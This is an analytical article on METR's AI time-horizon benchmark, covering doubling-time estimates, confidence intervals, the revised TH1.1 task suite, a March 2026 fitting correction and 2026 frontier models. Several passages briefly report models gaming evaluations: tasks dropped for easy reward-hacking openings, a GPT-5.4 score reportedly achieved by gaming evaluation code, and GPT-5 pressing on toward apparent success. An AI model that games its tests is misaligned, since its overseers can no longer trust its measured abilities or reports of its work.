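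Time horizons doubled about as quickly between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The first increase took about 1,020 days and the second about 880, which gives doubling times of roughly 197 and 189 days. Progress seemed to slow at GPT-5 partly because OpenAI had released o1 and o3 since GPT-4, so users compared GPT-5 with o3, which was four months old.

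People who followed METR's chart closely disagreed about which earlier pace the new models should have matched. A comment under the forum post *Will the journey from here to AGI feature “aha” moments?* argued that the strategy behind the reasoning models, longer chains of thought and rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning, had begun to fail. Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had all fallen below the fast trend that ran from GPT-4o to o3.

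On METR's TH1 figures, the time horizon rose from 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 94 minutes for o3, doubling every 101 days. At that pace, GPT-5 would have reached about 3 hours 25 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about 7 hours. But that pace is faster than the underlying trend, because GPT-4o came at the end of a flat stretch, barely ahead of the GPT-4 version from six months before, and o3's horizon was unusually long for its date. Later models will therefore usually fall below a line drawn through those two.

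The doubling time for 2025 depends just as much on the starting model. The following figures use METR's TH1 horizons and the release dates:

| From | To | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | 126 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 165 days |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 204 days |
| o3 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 247 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 185 days |
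| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 184 days |

Growth was faster than the published trend when measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but matched the trend or was slower when measured from o3. The last two rows compare models of the same type from the same company, an approach that a commenter in tdko's thread argued for. He was replying to Cole Wyeth, who had taken Sonnet 4.5's failure to beat GPT-5 as a sign that growth was levelling off. The commenter pointed out that Sonnet was Anthropic's smaller model and that a larger one might be coming. A trend drawn from two models is very noisy, but the 185 days for Sonnet are not evidence of a slowdown.

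Wyeth also questioned what it meant for Sonnet 4.5 to work on software for 30 hours without a break, as Anthropic had said it could, if its horizon was under two hours. He knew that Anthropic was not claiming a 30-hour horizon, but he argued that long running times are poor evidence of ability, since one could make a weak model run for 30 hours by slowing it down. Another user suggested that METR's test might undervalue Sonnet 4.5. When a request contained a mistaken assumption, Sonnet tended to stop and ask, while GPT-5 kept going until it had something that looked like success. Users may prefer Sonnet's approach, but on an automatically scored task nobody is there to answer its question.

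The 80% horizons look more like a slowdown. o3 and Opus 4 both reached about 20 minutes, GPT-5 reached 26 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about 30. The rise from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max implies a doubling time of roughly a year. However, METR's curve has only two parameters, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. METR notes that getting better at very hard tasks can shorten a model's 80% horizon, because the fitted curve flattens.

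Results that METR published after October 2025 further weaken the case for a slowdown, because it depends on which evaluation software METR used. The horizons in the table came from Vivaria, METR's old software. On the same tasks in the new software, o3's horizon fell to 78 minutes and Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The doubling time from o3 to Sonnet 4.5 is 441 days on the old figures, which would be a serious slowdown, but 155 days on the new ones, which is faster than the published trend. METR found no statistically significant difference between the two setups for Sonnet 4.5, so its gain may be partly luck.

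Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, against 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. It added that the data also fitted a one-time jump at o3, followed by growth close to the historical rate. The table of releases fits the second description somewhat better, since the record-setting models stayed at about 1.2 to 1.4 times the published trend without pulling further away. Although these models were above the trend, the author cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He had thought that much larger reinforcement-learning runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

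METR used doubling times of both seven and four months throughout this period. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, gave a doubling time of seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". Fine distinctions about 2025, in either direction, were also hard to trust because TH1 had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for just six of them. METR researcher Tom Cunningham pointed out that if the estimated lengths of the long tasks were systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging how much progress had accelerated that year.

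Wyeth had called Sonnet 4.5 a single data point and said he might be proven wrong very soon. About six weeks later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max set a new record but was still below the four-month line. Five days after that, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured at 289 minutes.

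## Claude Opus 4.5 and its wide confidence interval

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and METR added it to the chart on 19 December. Its 50% time horizon of 289 minutes was the longest METR had published, according to METR's statement, reproduced in the LessWrong thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. It was two-thirds longer than that of the previous record-holder, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32.

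METR's January 2026 table lists the interval as 110 to 1,268 minutes. The upper end is about 40 minutes higher than the one METR announced, probably because of the random draws in the bootstrap. The calculations below use the January figures.

### Why the upper end was so loose

Finding the upper limit of a model's horizon requires many tasks that the model usually fails. TH1 had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Six of them had measured human times, and none was much longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.5 also did well on long tasks, passing about half of those between 4 and 16 hours by one commenter's count in the LessWrong thread.

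With so few clear failures at the top, the horizon depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its 27-minute tasks, and all 14 long tasks take people ten hours. Those two pass rates fix the slope β and the point where the curve crosses 50%:

| Long tasks passed, out of 14 | Slope β | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
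| 4 | 0.74 | 2.9 hours |
| 5 | 0.64 | 4.0 hours |
| 6 | 0.54 | 5.9 hours |
| 7 | 0.45 | 10 hours |
| 8 | 0.35 | 22.5 hours |

The fifth success adds about an hour to the horizon, and the eighth adds more than twelve hours. Each success flattens the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% only at a much longer task length. In the last row, that length is far beyond the longest task in the example.

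METR's real calculation uses all 170 tasks and is less fragile, but the bootstrap has the same weakness. Some rounds happen to draw more of the long tasks that Opus 4.5 passed, which moves the crossing point far to the right. Rounds that draw more failures move it left by much less. The interval is therefore lopsided, with an upper end 4.4 times the estimate and a lower end equal to the estimate divided by 2.6.

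The interval also leaves out error in the human times. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR calculated that 80% of its estimated task lengths were within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of three. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be too high than too low, which lengthens the horizons of the strongest models. METR found that this noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. When it capped all tasks at eight hours, the horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%.

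Accounting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that it lengthened the horizons by 28–47%. Letting the human times vary widened the models' intervals by 14%. If METR's workers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so these errors matter much more for a single model such as Opus 4.5 than for the trend.

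### A long 50% horizon beside a short 80% one

METR attributed the gap between the two horizons to a flatter success curve, because Opus 4.5's gains were concentrated on longer tasks. The formula that links them is:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

Opus 4.5's horizons of 289 and 27 minutes imply a β of about 0.58, so its 50% horizon is nearly 11 times its 80% horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 173 and 32 minutes imply a β of about 0.82 and a ratio of 5.4, close to the usual factor of five. These slopes give the following success rates:

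| Human time | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 43% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

The two curves cross at about 49 minutes. Opus 4.5 has slightly lower predicted success on shorter tasks and a growing lead on longer ones. Both curves are quite flat near 50%, so a lead of ten percentage points on four-hour tasks makes the horizon two-thirds longer.

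However, the curve fits Opus 4.5's results poorly. It predicts success on 53–63% of tasks between two and four hours, but the commenter counted successes on about a quarter. Most of those tasks are cybersecurity exercises, which Anthropic may avoid training on, and the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours. Another participant in the thread noted that Opus 4.5 had passed no tasks between 16 and 32 hours, where the curve predicts 25–33%. He thought the headline figure greatly overstated the gain.

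Failures on very easy tasks can also flatten the curve. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a person a few seconds, so a few failures there push the fit toward a shallower slope. This lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. METR tested this by editing the data so that the models passed every task under 15 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the successor Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were better than the real ones. The same edit did not substantially change Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, so these failures do not explain its record.

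METR also tested how well different curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and a version with one slope for all models did best. This suggests that fitting a separate slope to each model adds more noise than information, and that some of Opus 4.5's unusual gap is noise. A more flexible curve could fit the short and long tasks separately, which one of the time-horizon paper's main authors said would be better in a January 2026 METR note. But the suite had too few tasks to support many more parameters, and METR's analysis already required about 300,000 fits. The 80% horizon had been "kind of an afterthought".

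The gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% time horizons narrowed on TH1.1, which has more tasks. Its 50% horizon was 320 minutes and its 80% horizon was 42 minutes, a ratio of less than eight.

### Comparison with the seven-month and four-month lines

Opus 4.5 came out 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon on TH1 was 56 minutes. The two lines therefore predict:

Seven-month line: 56 × 2^(273/212) = 137 minutes

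Four-month line: 56 × 2^(273/122) = 264 minutes

The table shows the same calculation for METR's other measurements, each starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon in the same setup. All values except the ratios are in minutes.

| Measurement | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 (95% interval) | Seven-month line | Four-month line | Ratio to seven-month line | Ratio to four-month line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
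| TH1 | 56 | 289 (110–1,268) | 137 | 264 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| TH1 tasks, new evaluation software | 59 | 270 (106–1,258) | 144 | 278 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| TH1.1 | 60 | 320 (170–729) | 146 | 283 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

On TH1, Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 289 minutes, about twice the 137 minutes that the published trend predicted. The trend would not have reached 289 minutes until July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release. The December result favoured the faster, four-month line, which predicted 264 minutes. But it did not rule out either line, because both predictions lie inside the confidence interval, with 137 minutes near the bottom. If the 56-minute starting point is treated as exact, the interval is compatible with any doubling time from 61 to 280 days.

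The new software lowered the estimate slightly and left the interval as wide as before. The larger suite narrowed the interval, reducing its upper end from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human times for only five of them, so part of the extra precision depends on estimated lengths. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite nearly saturated, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported in November that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

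On TH1.1, the seven-month line predicts 146 minutes, just below the interval's lower bound of 170, while the four-month line predicts 283, well inside it. This is evidence against the published trend, but not strong evidence, because the comparison treats both the starting point and the slope as exact. With a doubling time of 171 days, the fast end of the range METR published in March 2025, the prediction would be 181 minutes, which is inside the interval.

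The estimate changed again on 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat and lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models. After the correction, Opus 4.5's horizon was about 294 minutes (4.9 hours). That is still about twice the seven-month prediction if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stays near 60 minutes, and the correction had a smaller effect on earlier models. But the seven-month prediction would be back inside the confidence interval if the interval's lower end also fell by 14% or more, and the correction reduced recent models' estimates by up to 20%.

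Other reasonable curves give even lower values. In METR's tests, they cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A 35% cut would reduce Opus 4.5's corrected estimate to about 190 minutes, or 1.3 times the seven-month prediction. That would put Opus 4.5 about as far above the published trend as the other record-setting models of 2025. This calculation is pessimistic, because Opus 4.6 was the model most sensitive to the choice of curve.

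### How METR, the press and forecasters presented the number

METR published the interval with the estimate and warned against taking its upper end literally, because the suite had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit. METR said it would be surprised if the true horizon were more than 20 hours, based on its experience of using the model, Opus 4.5's results on particular tasks and its other benchmark scores. It offered no similar judgment about the lower end.

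In METR's January note, the author wrote more bluntly that he had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. On TH1, those values are 1.5 and 2.9 times the seven-month prediction, so he was unsure only how far above the line the model was.

Press coverage led with the central estimate but usually mentioned the uncertainty. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported the 27-minute horizon at 80% success and METR's doubts about the upper limit. It also wrote, incorrectly, that the test covered only 14 samples. The suite had 170 tasks, and the 14 were probably the one-to-four-hour tasks that critics had singled out. In MIT Technology Review, *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (Huckins, 2026) put Opus 4.5 at about five hours, well ahead of the earlier trend, but said the true figure might be anywhere from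 two to 20 hours. METR's Sydney Von Arx told Huckins that people were reading too much into the graph.

Forecasters on LessWrong disagreed about how much to revise their expectations. One, who had bet Daniel Kokotajlo that horizons would level off before eight hours, now expected to lose. Another thought people were revising too much. He assumed that Anthropic's Opus models would improve at the same rate as its smaller Sonnet models, and calculated that Opus 4.5 was 4.5 months ahead of schedule on METR's 50% horizon. It was only 1.3 months ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and about on schedule on SWE-bench. He concluded that a horizon of 190 to 210 minutes was more realistic, about 1.4 to 1.5 times the seven-month trend's prediction. His method assumes that these measures should move together, and he did the modelling with GPT-5.2, so the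 result is a rough plausibility check.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defined the horizon as the task length at which Opus 4.5's success rate falls below that of METR's human contractors, instead of the length at which it falls to 50%. Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with the contractors, so the two success curves barely crossed, which gave an absurd horizon of more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people could do twice as well on the longest tasks, the same method would give 35.9 minutes. The author took this as a sign that METR needed better human baselines, although his projected date for human-level performance moved only from early to late 2026.

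## The revised task suite of January 2026 and the re-measured models

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) on 29 January 2026, six weeks after it added Claude Opus 4.5 to the chart. METR changed the tasks and the software that runs them, and re-measured 14 models. Most tasks in the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), so METR needed longer ones as models improved. The new measurements put the 2025 models further above the published trend.

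### What METR changed in the suite

TH1 had 170 tasks and TH1.1 has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. Only 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, are unchanged. All the added tasks come from HCAST. METR had left them out of the 2025 paper, but they later passed its quality checks. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, errors in the scoring code or an easy opening for reward hacking.

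TH1.1 consists of 157 HCAST tasks, the 66 very short atomic actions and five RE-Bench problems. About 15% of the suite is public, and METR asks developers not to train on it. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%.

TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1. METR relies on estimated human times for all but five of the 31. GPT-4 fails nearly all of these tasks, so their lengths affect only the later models' horizons. TH1.1 therefore overstates progress since GPT-4 if the estimates are systematically too long, and understates it if they are too short.

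### Separating the effect of the software from that of the tasks

METR had run TH1 on Vivaria and moved to Inspect for TH1.1, so a model's horizon could change because of the software as well as the tasks or random variation between runs. To isolate the software's effect, METR ran the same models on the same tasks in both systems.

METR compared the horizons of five models on the TH1 tasks in Vivaria and Inspect. Three were shorter in Inspect and two were longer. When METR compared each model's scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. Average scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher in Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant on only three tasks. METR found no systematic pattern among the outliers.

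METR also ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, and the results were almost identical:

| Model | New tasks in Vivaria | New tasks in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 116 min | 119 min |

METR concluded that the new software explained a relatively small share of the changes, and that the new tasks and random noise explained most of them. The exact split is uncertain even for o3, whose horizon rose from 94 minutes on TH1 to 121 minutes on TH1.1. The new software shortened o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but lengthened it by 3% on the new ones. The new tasks lengthened it by about a quarter with the old software and by more than half with the new software.

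GPT-5 was not among the models in this check, so its rise from 138 to 214 minutes cannot be split in the same way. Repairs to faulty tasks may explain part of it. Removing seven faulty tasks had lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 28%, so if the revision removed or fixed those seven, that would account for about half of the 55% increase. The software played no part in the change for the original GPT-4, because METR tested it on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI retired the model.

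### The old and new estimates

METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models. Of the other 19, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The table shows the models that matter most for the comparison, with horizons in minutes and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
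| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Every new estimate in the table is inside the model's old interval, except the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which is slightly below it. The horizons of the GPT-4 models fell and those of the 2025 models rose. If the new suite had simply been easier or harder, all the horizons would probably have moved in the same direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, which is the starting point for the ratios, barely changed, so almost all of the change in a later model's ratio comes from that model's own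 horizon.

### The doubling times

Lower horizons for old models and higher ones for new models make a trend line steeper. METR calculated the doubling time, in days, for three periods:

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 | Growth per year on TH1 | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onward | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
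| 2024 onward | 109 | 89 | 10-fold | 17-fold |

The doubling time for the full period combines TH1 and TH1.1 horizons, because METR did not re-measure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In this series, the lower values for GPT-4 and the higher ones for the 2025 models evidently cancel out. A straight line fits the combined data slightly less well than it fitted the TH1 data.

METR described progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on TH1.1. The doubling time is 21% shorter, which means 26% more doublings a year. Much of this change comes from the low end of the trend line. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on TH1 and 6.5 times on TH1.1, and GPT-4's lower score on TH1.1 accounts for about four-fifths of the difference. This calculation uses only two models, whereas METR's trend lines use all the record-holders it measured on each suite.

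In March 2025, METR found that time-horizon growth since 2023 was within 11% of the six-year rate. With later models included, growth since 2023 was 18% faster than the full-period rate on the original task suite (TH1) and 50% faster on the revised suite (TH1.1).

Readers took the result as a change in the rate of growth. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* gives tenfold yearly growth, which lies between TH1.1's rates of sevenfold for models since 2023 and 17-fold for models since 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

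### o3 and GPT-5 on both suites

The next table compares both models with the published trend and the four-month line, both of which start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on the same suite. All horizons are in minutes.

| Model and suite | Measured horizon | Published trend | Ratio to published trend | Four-month line | Ratio to four-month line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, TH1 | 94 | 66 | 1.4 | 75 | 1.3 |
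| o3, TH1.1 | 121 | 71 | 1.7 | 80 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, TH1 | 138 | 96 | 1.4 | 142 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5, TH1.1 | 214 | 103 | 2.1 | 152 | 1.4 |

On TH1, the time horizons of o3 and GPT-5 were both 1.4 times the published trend, and the ratio did not rise until Claude Opus 4.5 reached 2.1 in November. On TH1.1, the ratio is 1.7 for o3, 2.1 for GPT-5 and 2.2 for Opus 4.5, so most of the gain over the trend came by August, during the months when critics thought progress was stalling. The doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 is 204 days on TH1 but 137 on TH1.1, which removes much of the evidence for a slowdown that summer.

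On TH1, the published trend's predictions were well inside both models' intervals. On TH1.1, they are just below the lower limits, at 71 minutes for o3 (lower limit 74) and 103 minutes for GPT-5 (lower limit 117). This counts only narrowly against a 212-day doubling time. With a 171-day doubling time, the fast end of METR's original range, the predictions would equal the lower limits. The two results are also not independent, because an unusual mix of tasks would affect both models.

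### The correction of March 2026

The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 affected all these estimates. The fit should choose the horizon h and slope β that maximise the weighted log-likelihood, L, a measure of how probable they make the observed passes and failures. As METR explained in its March note, the software had instead maximised

10 × L − β²

The β² term is the penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. METR kept it in the code but made it negligible by replacing the 10 with 100,000.

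A lower slope tends to lengthen a strong model's horizon and shorten a weak model's. Most tasks are short relative to a strong model's horizon, so the data mainly determine the part of its success curve where success rates are high. Suppose the data fix a hypothetical strong model's success rate at 80% on one-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.75, its 50% horizon is 6.3 hours. With a slope of 0.70, the curve falls more gradually and the horizon is 14% longer, at 7.2 hours. For a weak model with a success rate fixed at 20% on one-hour tasks, the same change shortens the 50% horizon from 9.4 minutes to 8.3.

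METR's results showed the same pattern. The penalty had lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models, shortened those of weak models, and generally shortened 80% horizons. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, while for earlier models it had more effect on the 80% horizons.

The mistake had therefore made the trend slightly too steep. Even a 20% cut to Opus 4.5's horizon would lengthen the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 by only about 5%. The ratios for single models are more sensitive. If GPT-5's horizon fell by 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed the same, GPT-5's ratio to the published trend would drop from 2.1 to 1.7, and its ratio to the four-month line from 1.4 to 1.1. A 20% cut is probably too pessimistic, since the corrected horizon of Opus 4.5, a stronger model, was only about 8% shorter. Lowering the bottom of o3's interval by only 4%, or GPT-5's by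 12%, would bring the published trend's prediction back inside that model's interval.

All the horizons and doubling times in METR's January 2026 announcement predate the correction. The values METR first published in February for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex also predate it, as does the TH1.1 value for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to the update log on METR's time-horizon page. METR added GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos Preview in April and May, after the correction. Articles from before March may therefore give a longer horizon for a model than METR's current chart does.

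### Calling a model "above trend" after a change of tasks

METR thought the new tasks probably came from "a slightly different distribution of difficulty" and so reflected a slightly different trend. It had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks, so the mix could easily change as the pool grew. METR considered the new suite better overall and accepted a small change in what it was measuring.

The size of the shift supports this explanation. The new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is only just inside the TH1 interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. About two-thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1, so chance alone should have moved the result less. Part of the shift may also be because METR did not use exactly the same models for the two lines.

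A week before the release, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote in a note on the METR website that the distribution behind the suite was "not super well-defined" and that different reasonable choices could give quite different trends. He also explained that METR mostly builds tasks that current models cannot do but might manage in one or two years, and acknowledged that this could introduce selection bias. Such a bias could make progress look faster than it is. If METR chooses tasks because today's models fail them, those models will have short horizons for their date, and their successors will appear to improve quickly. Nobody has measured how much this affected TH1.1.

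A claim that a model is above trend is therefore incomplete without both the task suite and the doubling time. GPT-5 was above the published trend on both suites, but above the line with a four-month doubling time only on TH1.1.

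## The 2026 models that reached the limit of the suite

Between February and May 2026, METR added seven new models to the TH1.1 chart. The last and strongest, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so well on the longest tasks that METR could say only that its 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours. Two Anthropic models set records far above the published trend that year, but TH1.1 had too few hard tasks left to measure the gap.

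### The 2026 horizons against both lines

The horizons in the table include the March 2026 correction. The first five come from Donahue's *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (2026), which collected them from METR and Epoch AI. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news summary. Both lines start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon on TH1.1, the same anchor as in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026). The four-month line doubles every 122 days, close to the 129 days that Malo, Yu and Qiu calculated in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) from METR's data on models since 2023.

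| Model | Release date | 50% horizon | Published trend | Ratio to published trend | Four-month line | Ratio to four-month line | Record at release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 3.7 h | 2.4 h | 1.5 | 4.6 h | 0.8 | narrowly |
| Claude Opus 4.5, for comparison | 24 Nov 2025 | 4.9 h | 2.4 h | 2.0 | 4.7 h | 1.0 | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 5.9 h | 2.6 h | 2.3 | 5.2 h | 1.1 | yes |
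| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 5.8 h | 3.1 h | 1.9 | 7.1 h | 0.8 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 12.0 h | 3.1 h | 3.9 | 7.1 h | 1.7 | yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 5.7 h | 3.4 h | 1.7 | 8.4 h | 0.7 | no |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 7 Apr 2026 | at least 16 h | 3.8 h | at least 4.2 | 10.1 h | at least 1.6 | yes |

METR also added Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 April. It is not in the table, but its horizon is shorter than Mythos Preview's, the longest on the chart.

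Gemini 3 Pro probably set a record in November 2025, but this wasn't known until METR added the model in February. Its time horizon of 3.7 hours was just above GPT-5's 3.6 hours (before the correction), a difference far too small to be meaningful. Claude Opus 4.5, released six days later, was clearly ahead of it.

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both had slightly shorter measured time horizons than GPT-5.2. Over those three months, the ratio of OpenAI's horizon to the published trend fell from 2.3 to 1.7. The models that rose well above the four-month line in 2026 both came from Anthropic, so the apparent acceleration depends on one company's results.

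Before the correction, Aigazine reported GPT-5.3-Codex at roughly 6.5 hours, 12% above the corrected figure. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, 21% above the corrected estimate of 12 hours.

### How firm the 12 hours are

The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The lower end is above both the 3.1 hours predicted by the published trend and the 4.1 hours predicted by a 171-day doubling time, the fast end of METR's original range. The lower end for Opus 4.5 on TH1.1 was not above the 171-day prediction. If the one-hour starting point is exact, the Opus 4.6 interval is compatible with doubling times from 57 to 149 days, which include the four-month doubling time.

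METR's David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

METR's March note on modelling assumptions used Opus 4.6 as its main example. The next table sets its variants against the two lines, keeping Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour throughout:

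| Version of the Opus 4.6 estimate | 50% horizon | Ratio to published trend | Ratio to four-month line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published, before the correction | 14.5 h | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Corrected | 12.0 h | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Rough allowance for noise in the human times | 8.4 h | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 h | 2.3 | 1.0 |

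In every row, Opus 4.6 is more than twice as high as the published trend, but in the last row it is no longer above the four-month line.

The result in the last row depends on the five RE-Bench problems, all of which are public. Opus 4.5 did not always solve four of them, with success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Opus 4.6 scored 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% on the same four. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The problems reward optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at, so METR thought the scores were probably legitimate and took the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can move a horizon. Whether or not the scores were legitimate, five problems out of 228 account for most of the gap between a model on the four-month line and one well above it.

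METR can't observe the true length of a task, so it used a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation) to allow for noise in the human times. It added extra random error to those times, 200 times at each of several levels, and refitted the curve each time. The horizon of Opus 4.6 tended to grow as the error increased. METR then extrapolated this relationship back to zero error, which shortened the horizons of frontier models by about 30%. It called this estimate very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A 60% cut would leave Opus 4.6 at 4.8 hours, still 1.5 times the published trend but well below the four-month line.

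### Why the suite ran out at 16 hours

METR needs tasks that a model usually fails to put an upper limit on its time horizon, but no TH1.1 task is longer than about 30 hours, and only 31 are eight hours or longer. On 8 May 2026, the day it added Mythos Preview, METR put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longest tasks are less than twice that length.

METR's central time-horizon estimate for Mythos Preview was 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%, according to Malo and colleagues. With the logistic formula, those values imply a slope β of about 0.8 and predicted success rates of 65% on eight-hour tasks and 39% on 30-hour tasks. The predicted success rate therefore never gets close to zero within the suite, and METR had no group of tasks that the model reliably failed. With only 31 long tasks, chance alone can shift the average success rate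 by about nine percentage points, even if the tasks are unrelated. A shift of that size changes the 50% time horizon by a factor of about 1.6 (rough arithmetic, not a METR estimate).

When models outgrow an ordinary benchmark, their scores bunch up near the maximum, as they did on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. METR's scale has no maximum, so Lee observed that the confidence interval widens sharply instead. Adding longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and experienced programmers might have to leave their jobs for weeks to do it.

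Fitted horizons beyond the suite, such as 70 or 200 hours, also assume that difficulty follows the same pattern in longer tasks that nobody has tried. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the difficulty of tasks for AI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, though not between 2 and 30 minutes. They saw no reason why longer tasks would have to follow the same pattern.

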